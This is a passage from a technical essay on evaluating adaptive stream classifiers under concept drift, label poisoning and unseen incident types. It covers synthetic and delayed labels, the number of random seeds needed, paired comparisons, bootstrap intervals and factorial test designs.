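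Another method leaves production records unchanged and adds artificial labels. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The table had no usable outcome column, and 148 of its 158 numeric columns contained only zeros, so they invented two labelling rules. The first labels a row positive if its image similarity is above zero, and the second does the same with text similarity. The rules disagree on 57% of rows, and drift moves the labels from the first rule towards the second.

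Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario once. In their strong scenarios, the drift reaches 60% of the rows at 75% of full strength, which changes about 26% of labels (0.60 × 0.75 × 0.57) once the drift is fully active. A distributed kernel test, which compares whole distributions, raised an alarm at 80% of the drifting positions and 3% of the others. In the weak scenarios, where only about 1.4% of labels change, it detected no drift.

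The inputs come from production, but a formula computes the labels from them, as in SEA. The second rule also produces more positives than the first. In the strong scenarios their share rises from 22% to about 32%, so a detector could succeed just by counting labels. Even the weak drift raises the share by about 0.6 percentage points, more than four times the sampling error of the 100,000-row reference sample. Counting positives might therefore have revealed a change that the kernel test missed, unless natural differences between parts of the table hid it.

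The row order was artificial too. Pullu and colleagues sorted the rows by a hash of an identifier, which removes most patterns over time, much as shuffling does. Even so, one of the 50 segments of real data contained larger collections and lower similarities than its neighbours, and the tests reacted strongly to it. An alarm in that segment counted as false because no one had injected drift there.

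### Labels that arrive late or never

Carnier and colleagues assumed that each label arrives immediately after the prediction. They describe their results for adaptive learners as upper bounds, because security staff could not label real traffic that quickly.

Suppose labels in the running example arrive 500 records late. The first label to reflect the swap at record 4,000 then arrives at record 4,500. The swap affects a fifth of the records, so a learner that relies on labels gets about 100 answers wrong in the meantime. If labels were 3,000 records late, it would get about 600 wrong, and the first label to reflect the swap would arrive just as the certificate faults begin.

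Many monitoring systems track the inputs or the model's confidence while they wait for true labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested a combination of such signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with injected drift and waits of 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every case of drift that changed the inputs and none that changed only p(y|x). For the same reason, a learner may still report 90% confidence after the swap when only 70% of its answers are correct. Solozobov also notes that fraudsters can deliberately keep the statistical profile of normal transactions while changing what they do.

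Some labels never arrive, and the learner may influence which ones do. Suppose technicians check only the incidents that the learner files as database faults. After the swap, it files refused connections under "database", and it soon learns from the checks that these are now network faults. But it continues to file time-outs under "network", where no one checks them, so no one discovers that they have become database faults. It gets a tenth of all records wrong for the rest of the stream, about 600, while its accuracy on the checked records looks fine. A simulator that delivers every label won't show this problem. It needs a rule for who checks what, ideally based on how the real service works.

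### Incidents from deliberately broken systems

Fault injection produces symptoms by breaking a running system. AIOpsLab, led by Microsoft researchers, and IBM's ITBench run small online services on real cloud software, send them artificial traffic and cause a fault, such as a wrong configuration, which AI agents have to diagnose or repair. The symptoms come from actual software, but the benchmark designers still choose the faults, the service and the traffic. Each problem starts afresh, so these benchmarks do not test how a learner changes over a long stream. OpenRCA instead provides recorded measurements and logs from 335 failures in three business systems.

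Injected faults can be too easy to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that simple rules matched or outperformed published models on four popular benchmarks for locating faults. If a fault always produces the largest spike in the service where it was injected, a rule that picks the largest spike will find it. The researchers then built a harder benchmark from the 1,430 of 9,152 injected faults that had a visible effect on users. On this benchmark, 11 published models ranked the correct cause first in 21% of cases on average.

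Records of staged attacks can also contain errors. One well-studied case is CIC-IDS2017, the network traffic dataset that Zaro used in a corrected version. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) had to reconstruct or relabel more than 20% of its flows in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. The program that grouped packets into flows closed some connections too early, which left the last few packets as separate, nearly empty "attack" flows. Other flows were labeled as attacks although the attack had delivered nothing harmful. Classifiers scored better on the corrected data.

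Lanvin and colleagues (2022) also found attacks in CIC-IDS2017 that had no attack label. Such errors can lower a good detector's score. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 supposedly harmless flows are really port scans. A perfect detector flags all 1,000 and appears to have a false-positive rate of 1%. If the evaluator allows exactly 1%, these scans account for every permitted false positive, and a detector that ranks them above other attacks can miss some of those other attacks.

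### Checking a simulator

The easiest way to check a synthetic workload is to try a trivial rule on it. If the simulator gives certificate faults their own error code, the rule "flag any code that has not appeared before" finds all 300 with no false alarms, so the same result from a learner shows very little. The faults should share codes with older types, for example by producing refused connections. Simple rules can also reveal mistakes in a generator. Pullu and colleagues ran single-column tests on streams in which only p(y|x) was supposed to change. Several of these tests found nothing in four families of streams but detected every drift in the fifth, Random Tree, because its generator had accidentally rescaled the label column at each change.

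Pullu and colleagues also recommend comparing the share of changed labels with the calculated share, confirming that no label changes before the drift begins, and comparing the inputs before and after it. In the running example, the old and new answers should differ on 20% of records after record 4,000 and on none before.

The next check is to replay real incidents in their original order, with each label arriving when it originally did and all settings fixed beforehand. Few organisations have many well-documented incidents, so the result will be imprecise. A learner that handles 12 out of 12 could still have a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Even so, a replay can show whether the learner that did best in simulation also does better on real incidents. The evaluator can also train a classifier to distinguish simulated records from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the features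 it relies on show where the simulator is unrealistic.

The evaluator should also vary the simulator's assumptions, because a ranking may hold only for one setting. Suppose learner A has an error rate of 10% and keeps its rules until errors over 500 records exceed 20%, then takes another 500 records to relearn. Learner B retrains every 500 records whatever its error rate, and the smaller training set raises its usual error rate to 12%. The table gives the expected errors in the 6,000 records after an abrupt change at record 4,000, without certificate faults or false labels.

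| Share of records with a new answer | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 654 | 724 |
| 5% | 870 | 742 |
| 20% | 740 | 808 |

A does better when the change is too small to matter much or large enough to trigger its alarm. At a 5% swap, A's error rate rises to 14.5%, its alarm probably won't go off, and B does better. A test using only the 20% swap would have favoured A and missed this weakness. A similar sweep can cover label delay, the strength of the warning signs and the mix of drift types. The report should state the range over which the winner stays the same.

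## How many seeds are enough, and what should a seed vary?

In the running example, one run covers 10,000 records but gives only one observation of how well the learner adapts, because all the records pass through the same model and each update affects later predictions. If the learner happens to discard too many rules after the swap at record 4,000, it gets hundreds of records wrong for that single reason.

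Suppose accuracy over the 1,000 records after the swap averages 0.80 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the predictions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being right, the standard deviation would be only √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013. Sampling error of this kind accounts for about a tenth of the variance (0.00016 of 0.0016), and differences between runs account for the rest. An evaluator who treats the 1,000 records of one run as independent would report 0.80 ± 0.025, but a realistic margin is about three times as wide.

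A long run can replace many short ones only if its steps are nearly independent, as they appear to be in Fernandez's one-seed simulation, where no model was learning. Conversely, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, warns that repeating a run does not make up for its being too short. If recovery takes 900 records, a hundred runs that stop at record 4,500 will all end too early to show it.

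### What should differ between runs?

In the running example, a new seed changes only some parts of the test. Whatever stays fixed limits what the results can support:

| Source of variation | How to vary it | What the result covers if it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated records | Draw a new stream | One sequence of incidents |
| Time of the change | Draw it from a range, such as records 2,000 to 6,000 | A swap at record 4,000 |
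| Choice of poison | Let the attacker choose again within the same budget | One set of false labels |
| Held-out type | Withhold each type in turn | Certificate faults |
| Learner's starting weights | Start from new random weights | One starting point |

Many studies vary only the starting weights, which often matter less than the data. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variation separately on five deep-learning tasks by changing its seed 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples. These models trained on fixed data sets, so the proportions may differ for data streams.

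Fixing a source makes the runs resemble one another, and their average then keeps an error that more runs cannot remove. If V is the variance of a single fully randomised run and ρ is the share of it that comes from the fixed source, the average of k runs has variance

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V .$$

The second term approaches ρV as k grows. In the running example, V is 0.04² = 0.0016. If everything varies between runs, 20 runs give a standard error of 0.009. If half the variance comes from the generated records and all 20 runs use the same records, the standard error is 0.029. The evaluator would not notice, because the standard deviation across runs would be only 0.028 and the calculated 95% interval would be a misleadingly narrow ±0.013.

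Bouthillier and colleagues found that when they varied only the starting weights, the averaged result was never more precise than that from about two fully randomised runs, however many runs they averaged. Varying everything except the choice of settings matched the precision of between 2 and 100 fully randomised runs, depending on the task. For 100 runs, this took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when they also repeated the search for settings each time.

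Runs that share some of their randomness are not fully independent. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) describes training four models on each of four randomly reduced data sets. This design can separate the effect of the data from that of the starting weights. But if the data contribute twice as much variance as the weights, the 16 runs estimate the average only as precisely as about five fully independent runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a collection of language models with 25 pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each. To avoid shared randomness, it takes only one fine-tuning seed per pretrained model, which gives 25 runs instead of 125.

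### More seeds or more scenarios?

How to spend a budget of runs depends on where the variation comes from. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, compared two agents that search for an object in a small grid world, one with memory and one without. Each agent trained with 30 seeds and played on 64 test maps, and each trained model played three more times to measure how much its score varied by chance. For $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ plays per map, the average score has variance

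$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m} .$$

The second term covers seeds that do unusually well or badly on particular maps. The last term matters only for claims about new maps, and adding seeds doesn't shrink it. For the agent without memory, $\sigma^2_{\text{map}}$ was 0.091. With 64 maps, the 95% interval for new maps therefore cannot be narrower than about ±7 percentage points. An interval of ±5 points needs at least 140 maps, even with unlimited seeds.

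Scenarios play the same role in tests of adaptive learners. Suppose an evaluator has 60 runs to estimate a learner's average accuracy across many possible changes, and scenarios and seeds each contribute a standard deviation of 0.04. Three scenarios with 20 seeds each give a standard error of 0.024, while 20 scenarios with three seeds each give 0.010. Using 60 scenarios with one seed each would lower it to 0.007, but the evaluator could not tell differences between scenarios from differences between seeds. These figures assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the changes the learner will face, which is hard to achieve in practice.

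The running example has only six incident types to hold out. If the learner handles all six, and they are a random sample of future types, it could still be unable to handle up to 39% of future types (at 95% confidence), no matter how many seeds are run per type.

More seeds also don't explain what causes a difference. Reveron-Fonseca's agent with memory led by 25 points on average and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds, with one tie, so the gap was repeatable. Finding the cause took a different comparison. In further experiments, an agent of the same size without memory came within 3.3 points once it received the current time step as an input, so most of the advantage came from knowing the time.

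### How much can three, five or twenty runs show?

The 95% interval for an average over n runs is the average plus or minus

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where s is the standard deviation between runs and $t_{n-1}$ is a factor from Student's t distribution. This factor is 4.30 for three runs and 2.09 for 20, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is itself very uncertain. The table uses s = 0.04.

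| Runs or pairs | Half-width of the 95% interval | Smallest possible p-value, Wilcoxon test | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.0625 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.000002 | 14% |

The third column applies to the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods on matched runs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the methods do not really differ. The test ranks the differences by size and computes p from every possible combination of plus and minus signs. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the two most extreme are all plus and all minus, so p cannot fall below 2/32 = 0.0625. A test at the 5% threshold therefore needs at least six pairs.

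Paired t-tests have no such minimum, which is how Zaro's five-seed comparisons reached p-values below 0.001. However, these tests assume that the differences are roughly normally distributed, and five differences are too few to check this.

The last column is for yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery after the swap. If a learner fails in a share q of runs, it gets through n runs without failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. The highest failure rate compatible with this result at one-sided 95% confidence is therefore

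$$q=1-0.05^{1/n} .$$

Five recoveries in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

Yes-or-no results also discard information. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as learned once success stayed above a threshold for two tests in a row. Replaying the saved models reversed this result for 8 of the 30 seeds used for the agent with memory. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points in the share of seeds that learned the task would take 93 seeds, while detecting the same difference in final success would take 11. A result of "recovered" could be just as unstable if a learner's accuracy stays near the threshold, so reports should also include the accuracy.

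### How many runs does a comparison need?

Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, drew attention to this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, and some splits will show a large difference by chance, so this result alone doesn't show how common the problem is.

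Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also found a statistically significant difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm, with five seeds each (p = 0.031). They then estimated how often this happens by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, gave false positives slightly more than the intended 5% of the time. A bootstrap test gave them about 10% of the time.

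A study must also have enough runs to find a real difference. The chance of finding it is called power, and 80% is a common target. For two independent groups with standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ, the approximate number of runs per group is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} .$$

The constants correspond to a two-sided 5% threshold and 80% power. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation requires 16 runs per group by this formula and 17 by an exact calculation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to improving trained models with reinforcement learning, applies the formula to a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a gain of five percentage points then requires 16 seeds per method, while three points require 44 and two points require 99.

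The number of seeds needed can differ greatly between comparisons in the same study. In the earlier table of baselines, the learner scored 0.80 after the swap, the frozen model 0.70 and the model rebuilt every 500 records 0.78. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, four runs per method are enough to distinguish the learner from the frozen model, but 64 runs per method are needed to distinguish it from the rebuilt model.

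Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to measure how often method A beats method B in a single run, and suggest 75% as a meaningful level. For normally distributed scores with equal variances, this is a difference of about one standard deviation. They calculate that each method needs 29 runs because they aim for 95% power. In simulations based on their five tasks, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and gave about 10% false positives.

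The formula needs an estimate of σ, which usually comes from a pilot study. Colas and colleagues show that an unlucky five-run pilot can lead researchers to plan 7 runs when they need 17, so they advise at least 20 pilot runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.04, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.073, which would more than triple the number of runs required. A ten-run pilot is therefore a reasonable start if the evaluator allows a generous margin.

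Evaluators should also decide in advance when to stop adding seeds. If they test after each of five equal batches of seeds and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory maintenance in AI agents, set its number of seeds beforehand at three for baselines, five for the main comparisons and 20 for simulations. It used eight for one pair of methods and allowed an extension to 11 for greater precision.

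A non-significant difference isn't evidence that two methods perform equally well. If a builder wants to claim that a poisoning filter lowers performance on clean data by at most two percentage points, the usual approach is to check that the 90% interval for the difference lies within two points of zero.

### Why should methods share seeds?

Two competing methods can share seeds in the same way as the poisoned and clean runs did earlier. With r runs in total, equal variances and a correlation of ρ between the methods' scores, this is as precise as

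$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{r}{1-\rho}$$

runs with separate seeds. At a correlation of 0.9, paired runs are worth ten times as many unpaired ones. The standard deviation of the difference between the learner and scheduled retraining is then 0.018. Nine pairs, or 18 runs, are enough to detect their gap of 0.02, instead of the 128 runs that two independent groups of 64 would take. If the paired differences themselves have a standard deviation equal to the gap, about ten pairs are enough.

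*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a government learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, basic income lowered the wealth Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave a wider interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

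The benefit of pairing depends on how the learners' scores are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 18 pairs, slightly more than the 17 runs per method needed without pairing. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise. A negative correlation could arise if streams that suit a learner with a long memory are hard for one that forgets quickly, so the pilot should also measure the correlation.

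The runs in each pair must match. *ERRAND* requires compared runs to have the same recorded seed and drift schedule. Even then, its language-model servers introduce randomness that the seed does not control. Bouthillier and colleagues note that sharing a seed for starting weights helps little when two methods have different network designs, but does no harm.

### Bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

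To calculate a bootstrap interval, the evaluator resamples the observed runs instead of using a formula. Each resample draws n runs at random from the n available, allowing repeats, and averages their results. After several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. For a paired comparison, the evaluator draws whole pairs. Drawing individual records instead of runs would wrongly treat records from the same run as independent.

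Bootstrapping works poorly with few runs because the resamples keep repeating the same few values. With five normally distributed scores, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true average only about 85% of the time. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs.

By contrast, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that ten runs can be enough. They averaged 260 scores, from ten runs on each of 26 Atari games, and resampled separately within each game. With three runs per game, their confidence intervals were too narrow. An evaluator with ten runs of a single scenario has only ten scores, so the advice of Colas and colleagues is the better guide in that case.

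Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising scores across tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This limits the influence of extreme scores and gives narrower confidence intervals than the median. On the Atari games, the median needed 50 to 100 runs for adequate precision.

However, the interquartile mean can hide failures to adapt because it excludes the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. If 16 of 20 runs recover to 0.88 and four stay at 0.70, it excludes all four failures and equals 0.88, while the ordinary mean is 0.844.

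### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing a learner with three baselines on four measures takes 12 tests. If none of the differences is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

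Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the minimum number of seeds. A Wilcoxon test on eight pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0078, so a study with 12 such tests needs at least nine pairs for any of them to pass. Choosing one main measure and one main baseline in advance avoids most of this increase. Agarwal and colleagues would rather drop significance tests and report intervals, which show the likely size of a difference. But highlighting the most favourable of 12 intervals creates the same multiple-comparisons problem, so the correction still matters.

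### When are a few seeds enough?

Three to five seeds can be enough for a large effect. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that three are enough for a gap of 20 percentage points. If one learner keeps its accuracy after the swap while another's falls from 0.90 to 0.20, 50 repetitions add little. One clear failure can also disprove a claim that a learner always recovers.

Computing time also limits how many seeds evaluators can run. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. When runs need this much computing, spreading a few over many scenarios is often more informative than repeating one scenario many times. Most stream learners need much less computing, so their evaluators have less reason to stop at five runs.

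Using only a few seeds can mislead evaluators when differences are small. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), which examines how well a group of models can estimate its own error, compares results from three seeds with those from 100. Several patterns seen with three seeds, mostly in subtle measures such as the stability of error estimates, disappeared or reversed with the full 100. Evaluators who have only a few paired runs can reduce the risk by publishing the difference for every seed, so readers can see whether one unusual run produced the average.

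## How can drift, poisoning and unseen incidents be tested together?

A learner can pass separate tests for drift, poisoning and new incident types and still fail when two of them occur at once. For example, a filter that discards every training record whose label contradicts a confident prediction will remove nearly all the false labels in a poisoning test without drift. After the swap at record 4,000, it also removes the correct new labels for time-outs and refused connections, so the learner never relearns them. It may discard the first certificate faults too, if the learner confidently classifies them as an old type. Training on every label avoids these mistakes but makes the learner easy to poison.

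Separate tests also let a builder use different settings in each, such as a short memory for drift and a long one for poisoning. Both results may be accurate even though no single version of the learner achieves both. A joint test should therefore test one version, with fixed settings, under every condition.

### Did the world change, or did someone lie?

Suppose that from record 4,000 onward, every time-out has the label "database" instead of "network". Either time-outs now have a different cause, or someone is falsifying the labels. The learner receives the same records in both cases, so it makes the same predictions. If it predicts "database" for a share r of the time-outs, its error rate on them is 1 − r if the change is real and r if the labels are false. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or higher, regardless of the algorithm or the length of the stream.

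Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data are not enough to tell which explanation is true. The attacker in the running example has enough false labels to create this problem. The two swapped codes make up a fifth of the records, so 500 false labels can imitate the entire swap across 2,500 records.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* points to a related gap in most definitions of drift, which describe a change in p(x,y) but not which part of the data-generating process changed. The paper classifies drift by its cause, such as a change in outside influences or in the process that produces the correct answer. Poisoning adds another possible cause, a change in the step between the correct answer and the label the learner receives. A simulator records which step changed, but the learner receives only the resulting data.

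To tell the two cases apart, the learner needs information from outside the stream, and the test report must state what information it receives. One option is a few labels audited by a trusted person. If audits are always right, one audited time-out is enough to tell the cases apart. If auditors make mistakes 5% of the time, the majority of three independent audits is wrong 0.7% of the time.

Finding the right records to audit is harder. A random audit needs 14 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a swapped code, or 149 if the change affects only 2% of records. Auditing records whose labels contradict the learner's predictions finds swapped codes faster, but Korycki and Krawczyk warn that an attacker can exploit this by producing records that look worth checking until the budget for experts runs out. Choosing some of the audited records at random limits the damage from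 such an attack.

Audits also take time. Suppose the first result arrives 1,000 records after the labels change. A learner that waits for it makes about 200 extra errors if the swap is real, and a learner that accepts the new labels immediately makes about as many if they are false.

A limit on how many labels the attacker can falsify can replace the audits. If the limit is 5% of the labels in any 500 records, at most 25 of them are false. The real swap produces about 100 contrary labels in 500 records, so most of those must be genuine. This works only if the limit holds in practice, so the limit is part of the threat model.

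### Two kinds of adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk use the term adversarial concept drift for poisoning that imitates or obstructs a real change. They distinguish two kinds:

- In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts individual corrupted records, with false labels or altered inputs. They expect this to impair adaptation to a real change but not to cause a false alarm.
- In a concept-based attack, the false records fit together and resemble a genuine new concept. This can cause false alarms as well as misdirect or block adaptation, and filters for outliers may miss it because the records support one another.

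They also warn that a learner that treats all unfamiliar data as corrupt cannot adapt to real change. Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the records it receives, and raises an alarm when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To protect against poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme records on training and uses a model of noise to disregard inputs that look corrupted.

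To measure robustness, they propose the Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR). Let $M_0$ be the performance on the clean stream and $M_l$ the performance at poisoning level l. Then

$$\text{RLR}_l=\frac{M_0-M_l}{M_0},\qquad \text{RLR}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\omega_l\,\text{RLR}_l,\qquad \sum_{l=1}^{L}\omega_l=1,$$

where L is the number of levels and the weights $\omega_l$ let the user emphasise strong attacks.

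The combined formula wrongly divides by L, the number of poisoning levels, even though its weights sum to 1 and already produce an average. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 on the clean stream and 0.88, 0.86, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.72 at five poisoning levels. The average relative loss is 0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.02. With five levels, its result can never exceed 0.20.

The published scores run from 0.07 to 0.95, so they cannot come from this formula. Korycki and Krawczyk also treat the highest score as the best, although RLR measures a loss. The scores may instead be the share of performance that remains, which would be 0.90 in the example. Anyone who uses the measure should drop the extra division and state whether higher or lower scores are better.

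Even a corrected RLR can favor a learner that doesn't adapt. Poisoned training labels don't affect a frozen model, so its RLR is zero however badly it handles drift. Evaluations should therefore report RLR alongside an $M_0$ measured on a stream that contains real change.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested six detectors, each with the same adaptive decision tree as the classifier, on six synthetic and six real streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million records. They changed the labels of a random 5% to 25% of records for the instance-based attacks, and inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 records each for the concept-based attacks. Their detector had the highest score on every stream, averaging 0.82 under instance-based attacks and 0.75 under concept-based ones. WSTD, the next-best detector by average rank, scored 0.66 and 0.46.

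They also tested versions of their detector with one or both protections removed. These are the average scores over the 12 streams, including runs with few labels:

| Version | Instance-based attack | Concept-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Limit on extreme records only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise model only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Which single protection works better depends on the attack, so a test with only scattered false labels would have favoured the one that works less well against coherent attacks.

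The experiments have several limitations. The instance-based "attack" flips labels at random, but Korycki and Krawczyk themselves distinguish such noise from an attack. The concept-based results are surprisingly severe. Accuracy with the other five detectors eventually fell below random guessing, even though a hundred concepts of 250 records make up at most 2.5% of a million-record stream. Plots of accuracy between attacks would help explain why the classifier did not recover.

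All the false concepts were also short, so a detector could reject them by ignoring changes that lasted 250 records or fewer, and still accept longer real ones. An attacker who kept going for 2,500 records would get past this rule, so it does not solve the identification problem.

### Do drift alarms point to poisoned records?

If poison triggers drift alarms, the alarms might help to locate it. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) looked for this link in *Online AutoML*, using traffic from internet-connected devices. They trained five stream learners on data with false labels or random noise in the inputs, and counted how many alarms from the EDDM drift detector coincided with a poisoned record.

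With noise in 40% of the training records, the detector raised 24 alarms from one learner's predictions, and only one fell on a poisoned record. Alarms placed at random would have hit about 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 poisoned records, and the chance of hitting at most one is about 1 in 12,000. The overlap is therefore far below chance and is no evidence that the detector was finding the poison.

The results for false labels suggest a problem with the record positions. When every training label was false, the five learners without a defence produced 47 alarms. All 47 should have coincided with a poisoned record, but Nwokoye and colleagues report no overlap. They ran the detectors on the classifiers' outputs, so the alarm positions and the poisoned training record positions may refer to different sequences.

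Exact overlap is also a poor measure because a detector reacts to accumulated errors, so its alarm usually comes after the records that caused them. A better test would put the poison in a short burst, count the alarms over the next few hundred records, and compare that count with a matched clean run. The clean run matters because many alarms occurred without any poison. One learner produced 2 alarms in one unpoisoned run and 13 in another. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests for future work.

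Their defence, adversarial training, shows why a poisoning test should include a run without poisoning. The defence adds an extra sample to each training batch, altered in the same way as the attacker's data. One learner with this defence was right on 91% of cases when all training labels were false, but on only 15% when 40% were false and 11% when none were. This is probably because there are only two classes, so flipping labels corrects those in a fully poisoned stream but adds false ones to a clean stream. Even 91% is below the 94% the learner could get by always giving the more common answer.

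A combined test should also evaluate the classifier and the detector as one system. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked malware classifiers that work alongside drift detectors and averaged the results over 30 runs. Analysts check the samples that the detector ranks as most unusual, so an attack has to fool both components. Attacks that fooled the classifier did not always get past the detector, and a stronger attack sometimes succeeded less often against the combined system because it made the samples look more unusual. Testing the classifier alone can therefore overstate the danger, and testing only the strongest attack can miss the worst case. The study's trusted signal is the analysts' labels, which it assumes are always correct.

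### Checking a new model before it replaces the old one

A learner can also train a candidate model in the background and replace the old one only if the candidate passes a check on a few labelled records. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on three collections of network traffic. One check compares the two models on 32 labelled records and accepts the candidate if it is at least as accurate as the old model. A stricter version also rejects ties.

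When nothing had changed and each candidate trained on about a quarter as much data as the old model, always replacing the old model lowered balanced accuracy by 1.70, 0.65 and 0.24 percentage points on the three collections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on attacks and on harmless traffic. The strict check reduced these losses to 0.03, 0.19 and zero points. When candidates trained on as many records as the old model, replacement did no measurable harm and the checks made no significant difference. With candidates of this size, the strict check lowered balanced accuracy by 0.34 points on one collection under simulated drift.

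Input scaling also affected the results. In one set of runs with drift, candidates that had to reuse the old model's input scaling lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points, whereas candidates with their own scaling raised it by 1.03 points. An evaluator can therefore make the check look valuable by requiring candidates to reuse the old scaling.

Checks can also slow recovery. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues replayed traffic in its original order and measured the average gain in balanced accuracy over never updating. The table shows four of the replays, with gains in percentage points. The last column is for a check that collects evidence until it can limit the risk of wrongly judging the candidate to be better.

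| Replay | Always replace | Strict 32-label check | Check with a statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 35.3 | 28.8 | 0.9 |
| CICIDS2017, Thursday to Friday | 36.1 | 26.5 | 1.6 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 20% | 8.4 | 11.1 | 10.8 |

In the first two replays, the old model had become almost useless, and waiting for strong evidence before replacing it prevented most of the recovery. In the last replay, the old model still worked fairly well, and replacing it selectively helped. Always replacing the model did at least as well as never updating it in all 13 replays, so the harm from needless replacement appeared only in the constructed streams.

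These are averages over whole replays and do not give recovery times. As a rough guide, if the new model's advantage were constant while it was in use, keeping 28.8 of the 35.3 points would mean it was in use for 18% less time.

In the running example, suppose technicians audit one record in 50. Collecting 32 audited records from after the swap then takes 1,600 records. If the old rules are right 70% of the time and the candidate 88%, this delay causes 0.18 × 1,600 = 288 extra errors. Waiting for only eight audits would reduce this to 72, but there is a 17% chance that eight random records include neither of the swapped codes. For a change that affects only 2% of records, there is a 52% chance that even 32 audits include no affected record. If the two models differ only on the affected records, they tie in that case, and the strict check rejects a correct candidate.

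The check fails if its labels come from the poisoned stream, because a candidate that has learned the false labels will score higher on it than the old model. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues state that none of their checks protects against manipulated labels in the comparison set. A test that includes poisoning should therefore use audited labels for the check and count the time needed to collect them.

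### A factorial design for the running example

An evaluator can test drift, poisoning and an unseen incident type together in a factorial experiment, which runs every combination of the three. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight conditions. With four learners and the 20 seeds suggested by the earlier calculations, the total is 8 × 4 × 20 = 640 runs.

The learners should share the same base model so that any difference comes from one added part:

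- the plain learner trains on every label as it arrives
- the resetting learner also rebuilds its model after a drift alarm
- the filtering learner discards records that contradict a confident prediction
- the checking learner replaces its model only after a comparison on audited labels.

All four receive the same audited labels, one record in 50, and the plain learner simply trains on them.

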